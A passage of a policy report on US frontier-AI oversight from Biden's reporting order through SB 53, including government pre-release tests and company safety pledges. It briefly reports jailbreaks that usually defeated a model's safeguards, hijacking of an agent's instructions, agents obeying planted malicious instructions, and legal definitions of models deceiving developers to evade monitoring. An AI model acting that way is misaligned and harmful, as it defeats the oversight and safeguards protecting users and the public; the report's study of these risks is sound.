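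The information still had some value. Officials who knew of the finding could warn hospitals, ask the company to wait, or take the evidence to Congress. They could also compare what rival companies had found, which no single developer could do. Under the order, the government chose the questions instead of relying on each company to decide what to share and when, as it had under the voluntary commitments.

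Section 4.2 also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks. Biden based these rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an existing national emergency over foreign hacking. He based the developers' duty to report on the Defense Production Act alone, and the order did not specify which of the Act's provisions applied.

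### The survey and the proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a one-off mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It then published a proposed rule for a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September.

Under the proposal, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to correct any incomplete answers and seven days to answer follow-up questions. The questions would have to cover the subjects in the order but could also cover anything else that raised national security concerns. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm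 this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

This timetable did not require officials to review a model before its release. Suppose a developer sends its notice on 15 October and the bureau replies with questions on 20 October. The answers are due on 19 November. The developer can release its model on 1 November without breaking any rule, and officials may read the test results after the public has the model.

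The burden was small. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on compliance. With 15 companies, that is roughly 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau also noted that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so the rule mostly targeted future models.

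Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids the government from publishing companies' answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. This made it easier for companies to be candid about a dangerous finding, but customers, researchers and most of the people at risk would learn nothing from the reports.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024) that companies that ignored the rule could face civil and criminal penalties. He expected some version of it to take effect soon unless the next administration changed course. The developers did not object to the rule in principle. Anthropic asked the bureau to require reports twice a year instead of four times, allow more time to answer and handle the data securely. OpenAI wanted standardised questions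 limited to national security.

President Donald Trump revoked the order when he took office. The bureau had not finalised the rule by then, so the quarterly reports never began. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still lists the rule as a proposal.

### The US AI Safety Institute and its first joint test

Following Biden's order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. The institute's system was voluntary, and it could not require anyone to provide a model. Another part of the department was drafting a compulsory system at the same time.

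On 29 August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks and, with its British counterpart, suggest safety improvements. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service later noted that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include other frontier companies.

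The first published test under this arrangement concerned Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company released on 22 October 2024. The American and British institutes each ran their own tests during a limited period of access before the release. Staff first tried out a set of practice tasks, corrected any faults in the prompts or software that might hold the model back, and then ran the full set. They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports results in four areas:

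| Area | What the institutes did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | US testers set multiple-choice research questions | Mostly well below human experts, but sometimes above them when the model could use bioinformatics tools |
| Hacking | US testers set 40 public challenges and British testers set 47, most of them private | 32.5% solved in the US set, against 35% for the best comparison model; 36% against 29% on the British set's "apprentice" tasks |
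| Software and AI development | US testers asked the model to improve other AI models | 57% of the best human improvement, against 48% for the best comparison model |
| Safeguards | Both teams tried to trick the model into answering harmful requests | Known tricks usually worked |

The British institute withheld its biology findings. The models' scores on the American hacking test differed by 2.5 percentage points, or one challenge out of 40, which is far too small a gap to show which was better at hacking. Each challenge was either solved or not, so the standard error of a 32.5% score is √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points.

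The safeguard result was more troubling because publicly available techniques got past the model's built-in defences in most of the American tests. NIST added that other models had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections outside the model. The institutes had set no pass mark, so NIST could not call the result a failure.

The full report, the US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute's *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), warns readers not to treat its findings as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release", and that the tests may have understated what the model could do. The testers spent much less on each task than it would cost to employ a person, and users with more time would probably find better ways to prompt the model and defeat its safeguards.

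The institutes could therefore change Anthropic's decision only by persuasion. They shared their findings with the company before release, when it could still have strengthened a safeguard, restricted access or waited, but it did not have to do any of these. The institutes published the findings on 19 November, four weeks after launch, so anyone deciding on launch day whether to use the model could not see them. A second report, the US AI Safety Institute and UK AI Safety Institute's *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) on OpenAI's o1, followed in December.

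Government staff learned to test an unreleased model from a leading company, and they could check some of the developer's conclusions for themselves. The reporting rule would not have given them this experience, because it would have required companies to report on their tests but not to provide access to the model.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Republicans attacked the legal basis for mandatory reporting almost at once. In December 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Defense Production Act inconsistent, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). She said he had invoked it for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor production. Her complaint was about his priorities, while other critics argued that the order was unlawful.

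Their best argument was that the Act was meant to secure defence supplies. Chilson argued that AI was in no danger of running short, and the order itself cited the "rapid speed" at which AI capabilities were advancing. At a hearing recorded in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, said Biden had used a law meant to encourage production to curtail innovation. The 20 states in the Utah Attorney General's letter likewise argued that a president may order defence materials under the Act but may not supervise how an emerging technology develops.

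The Commerce Department based the duty to report on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The department reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software were already building AI into their products. A model used in a weapon could cause a fatal accident if it behaved unpredictably or an enemy manipulated it. Officials therefore needed safety and security results to know which models the defence industry could rely on.

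This reasoning is convincing for reliability and cybersecurity. It is less convincing for whether a chatbot helps novices make biological weapons, which has little to do with its usefulness in a tank. On such questions, the department argued that it had to prepare the defence industry for enemies who might misuse American models. Bullock answered more broadly that Congress has repeatedly widened the Act's definition of national defence, which now includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying California with natural gas during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

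Critics, including Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), also said there was no emergency. Chilson added that an "ongoing" duty to report implied an emergency without an end. This objection is weaker, because section 705 does not require an emergency. But the ongoing duty did differ from earlier surveys, including one of the AI industry in 1994, which were one-off, and President George H.W. Bush had warned in 1992 against using the section to intrude on businesses in peacetime. Bullock replied that nothing in the Act forbids a continuous survey. He also cited James Baker, a former military appeals judge who wrote CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century*. Baker had predicted that such a use would be controversial but considered the power "clearly written" and "strong".

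A third objection concerned Congress, which was considering dozens of AI bills but had passed none. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told the House hearing that the order raised serious concerns about the separation of powers. Representative Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that Congress had enacted only 31 laws that session, half of them to name post offices, and that its inaction obliged the president to step in. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed that Biden had used the Act because Congress had not legislated.

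Connolly's argument has political force but adds little legally. Under Justice Jackson's test, a president's power is uncertain when Congress is silent, so the order's legality still depended on section 705. The defenders had the better case on that section's wording, at least for a duty requiring a handful of companies to answer questions.

Some opponents worried more about the security of the data than about the law. Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the hearing, recalled that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before. She feared that a central list of the country's most powerful computing clusters would give foreign spies a list of targets. The confidentiality rule in section 705 did not address this risk because it binds only officials.

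No court settled the dispute. Only a company under the reporting duty was likely to have standing to sue, and Bullock found no developer inclined to try. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) observed that the precedent of Biden's order made it harder for a developer to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all. He also found it ironic that Republicans had called a mere reporting duty "overreach", given the Pentagon's later threat to Anthropic.

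### What ended on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked the order in a single clause, which Counsel Stack identifies as section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) opens by accusing the Biden administration of "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" across the government, without singling out AI. On March 17, Trump formally reported the revocation to the Speaker of the House in a letter that cited the emergency powers laws (White House, 2025).

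The instruction to collect safety reports lapsed immediately. The proposed rule and the plan to make cloud providers report foreign customers were left without the order they were meant to carry out. Developers no longer had to prepare for quarterly questions, and officials had to rely on whatever companies chose to tell them.

The revocation of Biden's order left Section 705 in place. The Commerce Department's power to run such surveys came from an earlier order, Executive Order 13603, so a later administration could send developers another mandatory questionnaire without waiting for Congress. The AI Safety Institute also survived, and in June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were not legally binding, so the revocation did not change their legal status. The companies' 2023 promises and NIST's risk management framework also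 remained.

The compulsory part of Biden's policy ended in a day, while the voluntary parts continued. Even when the order was fully in force, it had moved little of the responsibility for safety from developers to the government.

| Safety task | Who held it under the order | What changed on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Each developer, with optional guidelines from NIST | Biden's instruction to write guidelines lapsed |
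| Testing | Each developer, with government tests of some Anthropic and OpenAI models by agreement | The duty to report results ended, but the agreements remained |
| Deciding on release | Each developer | Nothing |
| Monitoring after release | Each developer, though the institute could also test released models by agreement | The planned quarterly reports were abandoned |
| Responding to incidents | Each developer, which had to describe its safety measures but took no orders on repairs | The duty to describe them ended |
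| Paying for harm | Whoever bore the loss, unless a court, contract or insurer shifted it | Nothing |

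## Whether companies kept their safety promises

When Biden's reporting requirement ended in January 2025, federal policy on frontier models again depended mainly on developers' promises. Most developers can show that they kept the easy promises, such as describing what a model can do, but far fewer have published evidence on the harder ones, such as protecting a model's weights from theft. By mid-2026, four leading developers had also weakened their potentially most costly promise, to stop work on a model they could not make safe.

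### Scores for the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. The promise on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models itself, whether it brings in outside testers, and whether the tests cover every danger on the White House list. For each of the 16 signatories, the researchers collected what the company had published up to 31 December 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

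The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off date. Small gaps, such as the one-indicator difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, mean little because the scorers initially disagreed on about one judgement in four.

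Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average for this promise is 17% in the study's summary and 23% in its results table, because Palantir is counted as scoring zero in the first figure and full marks in the second. On either count, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but that figure is inflated because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. The eight that do make them averaged 84%.

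The method's main weakness is that it measures disclosure rather than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well would score zero if it did not explain how, even if it had good security reasons for keeping quiet. Companies can also score better than their conduct deserves by disclosing a lot. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers did reject some companies' claims. Salesforce, for instance, cited a bug bounty scheme but did not say that the scheme covered its AI systems. Some zeros may not be breaches, because the researchers scored every company on its flagship model and the 2023 text exempted models below a certain level of power.

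The disclosure problem mostly doesn't affect the promise to publish safety reports, because a company that publishes nothing has not kept it. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations. This is the study's strongest evidence that companies fell short, although it is uncertain which models the promise covered.

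Six companies showed no evidence of any red-teaming, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed tests covering the whole list of dangers. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government, through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, companies made more demanding promises at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

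*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, committed each company to assess its models' risks before deploying them and, where appropriate, during training. Each company would also define thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it planned to stay below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The commitments went further than any of the White House promises by requiring that, "in the extreme", a company not develop or deploy a model if it could not bring the risk below its thresholds.

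But each company set its own thresholds, so one that set them high enough would never have to stop. The text called for outside advice on the thresholds, including from home governments "as appropriate", and for a way to assess whether a model had crossed them. Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

There was already reason to doubt such promises. At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

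The Seoul frameworks were due on 10 February 2025. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, graded the results in a public tracker. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, the group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral, Meta and xAI among those that had not delivered everything they promised.

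Few of the companies that had fallen behind caught up. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By then, four more companies had signed. METR's later list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still had twelve. Six signatories had published nothing, including Mistral, Inflection AI and China's Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise concluded that eight of the 20 signatories had not honoured the promise, although a published framework is about the easiest thing in the Seoul text for an outsider to check.

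### What the frameworks commit companies to

The twelve published frameworks vary widely in how much they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

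Those fields have had decades of practice, so low marks for a young industry are unsurprising. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing framework on each criterion. Companies can't blame the gap between 18% and 54% on the industry's youth, because at least one competitor has already made each of the missing commitments.

Much of the weakness is in the wording. Every company scored below 25% on specifying how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without defining them. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing, so executives could comply by briefly discussing a pause and then releasing the model. Seven of the twelve companies gave internal auditors no role. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The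 Seoul signatories had promised to give reasons for such changes, so these revisions themselves look like breaches.

Even a well-written framework does not show whether staff follow it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) found that compliance often remains unclear, and named Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as having promised to commission outside reviews of it.

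### The company ratings of 2025 and 2026

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, and each company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

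| Developer | 2023 commitments, scored by Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google (in the index, Google DeepMind) | 77% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | Not a signatory | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not a signatory | D- | D- (0.87) |
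| xAI | Not a signatory | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not a signatory | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not a signatory | Not rated | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's 83% and its C are compatible because the two assessments measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had published evidence of doing what it promised. The index's reviewers judged whether each company's precautions were good enough, including against a future system that escapes human control. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to deal with that danger.

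The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used evidence available up to 8 November 2025. The July edition added indicators on military use and major safety incidents, and a new expert joined the panel. These changes make grades harder to compare between the two editions and may partly explain OpenAI's fall from C+ to C. The reviewers also had to take companies' official statements as true.

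Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers that publish their model weights, since their business customers can add the safety controls they need. That is a fair point about tests of the bare model, but it does not explain why Mistral had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, 17 months after the deadline.

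The index also shows that companies can interpret a promise of outside testing loosely and still say truthfully that outsiders tested a model before its public release. Its reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely.

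### The retreat from promises to pause

The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic gave the longest explanation for its change.

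Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, made "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, Anthropic had to put stricter safeguards in place against misuse and theft. If it could not do so in time, it would pause development and deployment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now distinguishes between measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do and measures it recommends for the whole industry. Protecting model weights against hackers working for the most capable states is one of the industry-wide recommendations.

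Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The first reason, which the policy itself sets out, is competition. If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
- Capability thresholds proved hard to measure. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not prove that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.
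- Federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and the government action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt had been slow to come.
- One company cannot build some of the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

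The argument from competition is the most important, but Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind. The difficulty of measuring whether a model is dangerous doesn't clearly favour dropping the pause either, since doubt can equally be a reason to wait. Anthropic reports that it was cautious in such cases and added the safeguards.

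The old promise was also weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research group GovAI, describes an escape clause in the earlier versions. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency. The second version widened it so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund already thought a real pause unlikely. But many people had taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so it lost trust when it changed the policy, even if the change altered little in practice.

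They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They think admitting the constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They still see a loss, because a pause by a leading developer would have been a credible warning to governments, and a report in which the company calls the risk too high but justifies release will not have the same effect.

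In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals on which it will grade itself. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's better ones where the cost is similar. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significant extra risk inside the company. One report appeared in August 2026. It seems to have been fairly frank, judging by *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi (2026), which describes a case of unrestricted, unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

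The policy requires outside experts to review these reports only in limited circumstances, and Anthropic can change its terms quickly. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy in April and May 2026.

The new policy also lets Anthropic justify a release partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk competitors have already created, if its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the report. This can mislead when several developers reason the same way. Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and five developers each plan a model that would add 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully report that its model adds little, but together the five models would double the risk to 2%.

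The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* warned of a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy had from the beginning focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors.

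Some reviewers for the July index were just as critical. One judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse it. Several reviewers said Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of permanently losing control of it, and one called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". Axios quoted the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies acknowledge the great risks of superintelligent AI but "continue racing to build it".

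The same index ranked Anthropic first, but a company can lead its industry and still fall well short of safe. The February decision is good evidence that Anthropic may not keep its promises when doing so becomes difficult. It is weaker evidence on whether Anthropic should be competing at the frontier at all. That depends on whether a cautious company at the frontier reduces the danger more than its competition adds to it, which neither Anthropic nor its critics have found a way to measure.

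Developers are still open to pausing. The Future of Life Institute records that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All of them would require companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify, and none offered to stop first.

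### What the promises changed

By 2026 the leading developers were doing many things they had promised in 2023 and 2024. They published safety frameworks and system cards (reports on a model's tests and limitations), paid outsiders to find flaws, and gave some government testers access to models before release. It is harder to show that the promises were the reason.

OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House announcement, so the promise to publish such reports at most made an existing practice more common. Reporting on what their models can do was the only kind that all 16 companies did, and Wang and colleagues credit market forces for it. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% in the study, while the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. The researchers suspect this is because the commitments suited the first group's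 business better.

They also scored only companies that had made the commitments, so they could not compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's programme. They recommended that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to show what they had changed. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments with its actions.

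The promises helped bring about government testing, but they were not enough by themselves. Only two of the 16 White House signatories had agreements with the US institute by the end of 2024, and those agreements depended on the government setting up a testing body after the two companies had signed.

The case that the commitments had an effect is strongest for safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that three of the original 16 Seoul signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before the summit. By March 2025, weeks after the Seoul deadline, nine more companies had published theirs. The commitments probably led many of those nine to publish sooner. However, in July 2026 the signatories Mistral and Z.ai had no framework, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek, which had not signed.

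Anthropic's policy gives a rare account of a safety promise changing a product. To meet the policy's standard for models that might help build biological weapons, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. The account is Anthropic's own, but it links a specific duty to the technology developed to meet it. Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within months. If that is right, a competitor's example achieved as much among the leading developers as any promise to a government.

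The safety frameworks have also lasted longer than some of the pledges in them. California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks when writing rules that require developers to publish such documents. The Future of Life Institute found that companies were issuing fuller versions as the legal deadlines approached.

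## The return to developer discretion and the response of the states, January 2025 to March 2026

After President Trump revoked the duty to report in January 2025, no federal rule required a developer to tell the government whether its models were safe, and his administration chose not to introduce one. California and New York then passed laws requiring companies to follow the safety frameworks they had written for themselves. The White House responded with a campaign against state AI laws.

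### Federal policy without a reporting duty

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 on 23 January 2025, three days after the revocation. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), as the order is titled, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order does not contain the word "safety". It told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. An agency that could not cancel a rule at once had to grant every exemption the rule allowed in the meantime. The order gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

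The order does not assign responsibility for safety to developers, but it did not need to, because under Biden they had already set their own standards and decided when to release their models. The difference was that the federal government no longer planned to ask for their test results.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would continue government testing of AI models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in government, sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical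 weapons". It would also look for backdoors in foreign models and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

Biden's order also covered the risks that a model could copy itself or use deception to escape human control. Neither risk is on CAISI's list, although the words "such as" indicate that the list is not exhaustive.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

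The testing record mostly supports the second view. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in place, and in 2025 CAISI's staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. They could take over a session about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws within one business day.

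In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI did not need permission for this work because anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. It still needed the developer's consent to test an unreleased American model, and it had no power to delay a release, whatever it found.

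The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compares this to the space race. The plan created no new legal duties, as Lazzarotti pointed out in *White House Releases America’s AI Action Plan*. But it acknowledged that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier models for such risks in partnership with their developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI praised this section in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025), while noting that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

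### Competition with China and the cost of rules

The administration mainly argued that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's technical standards and gain the economic and military benefits, so rules that slow American developers would hand influence to China. The DeepSeek results lend this some support, since a world that runs on models with weaker safeguards is less safe even if every American developer behaves perfectly. Vice President JD Vance also warned at a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

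Both arguments are hard to apply to the reporting duty that Trump removed. The Commerce Department expected reporting to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which would have cost $1 million a year at $200 an hour. Developers would also have had to explain how they protected their model weights from theft. Stealing an American model is one of the quickest ways for a rival to catch up, so a government worried about China had good reason to want that information.

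A defender of the revocation could reply that the burden of reporting goes beyond paperwork, because officials who learn of a worrying test result will want to act on it, and a duty to report can become a duty to wait. That may well be true, but whether it is a reason against reporting depends on whether a delay would sometimes be justified. The administration's 2025 documents do not address that question.

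### California's SB 53

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to the controversy over that bill. Newsom signed the result, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

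In *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient".

The law applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a model that used 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 3 × 10^25 in later rounds is covered. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

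A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside assessors, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model or substantially modified version, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside assessors. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

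The duty to comply is SB 53's main advance on the Seoul commitments, because a company that ignores its own framework now breaks the law. But the duty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise, such as to pause if a model passes a certain test, but faces almost no risk if it only promises to "consider" pausing. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but sets no minimum for how strict it must be. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which leaves it freer to change that policy.

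Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
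- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model also gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Under these definitions, a company might not have to report that a spy agency had copied its most dangerous model if nobody had yet been hurt.

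That gap came from the bill's late amendments. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

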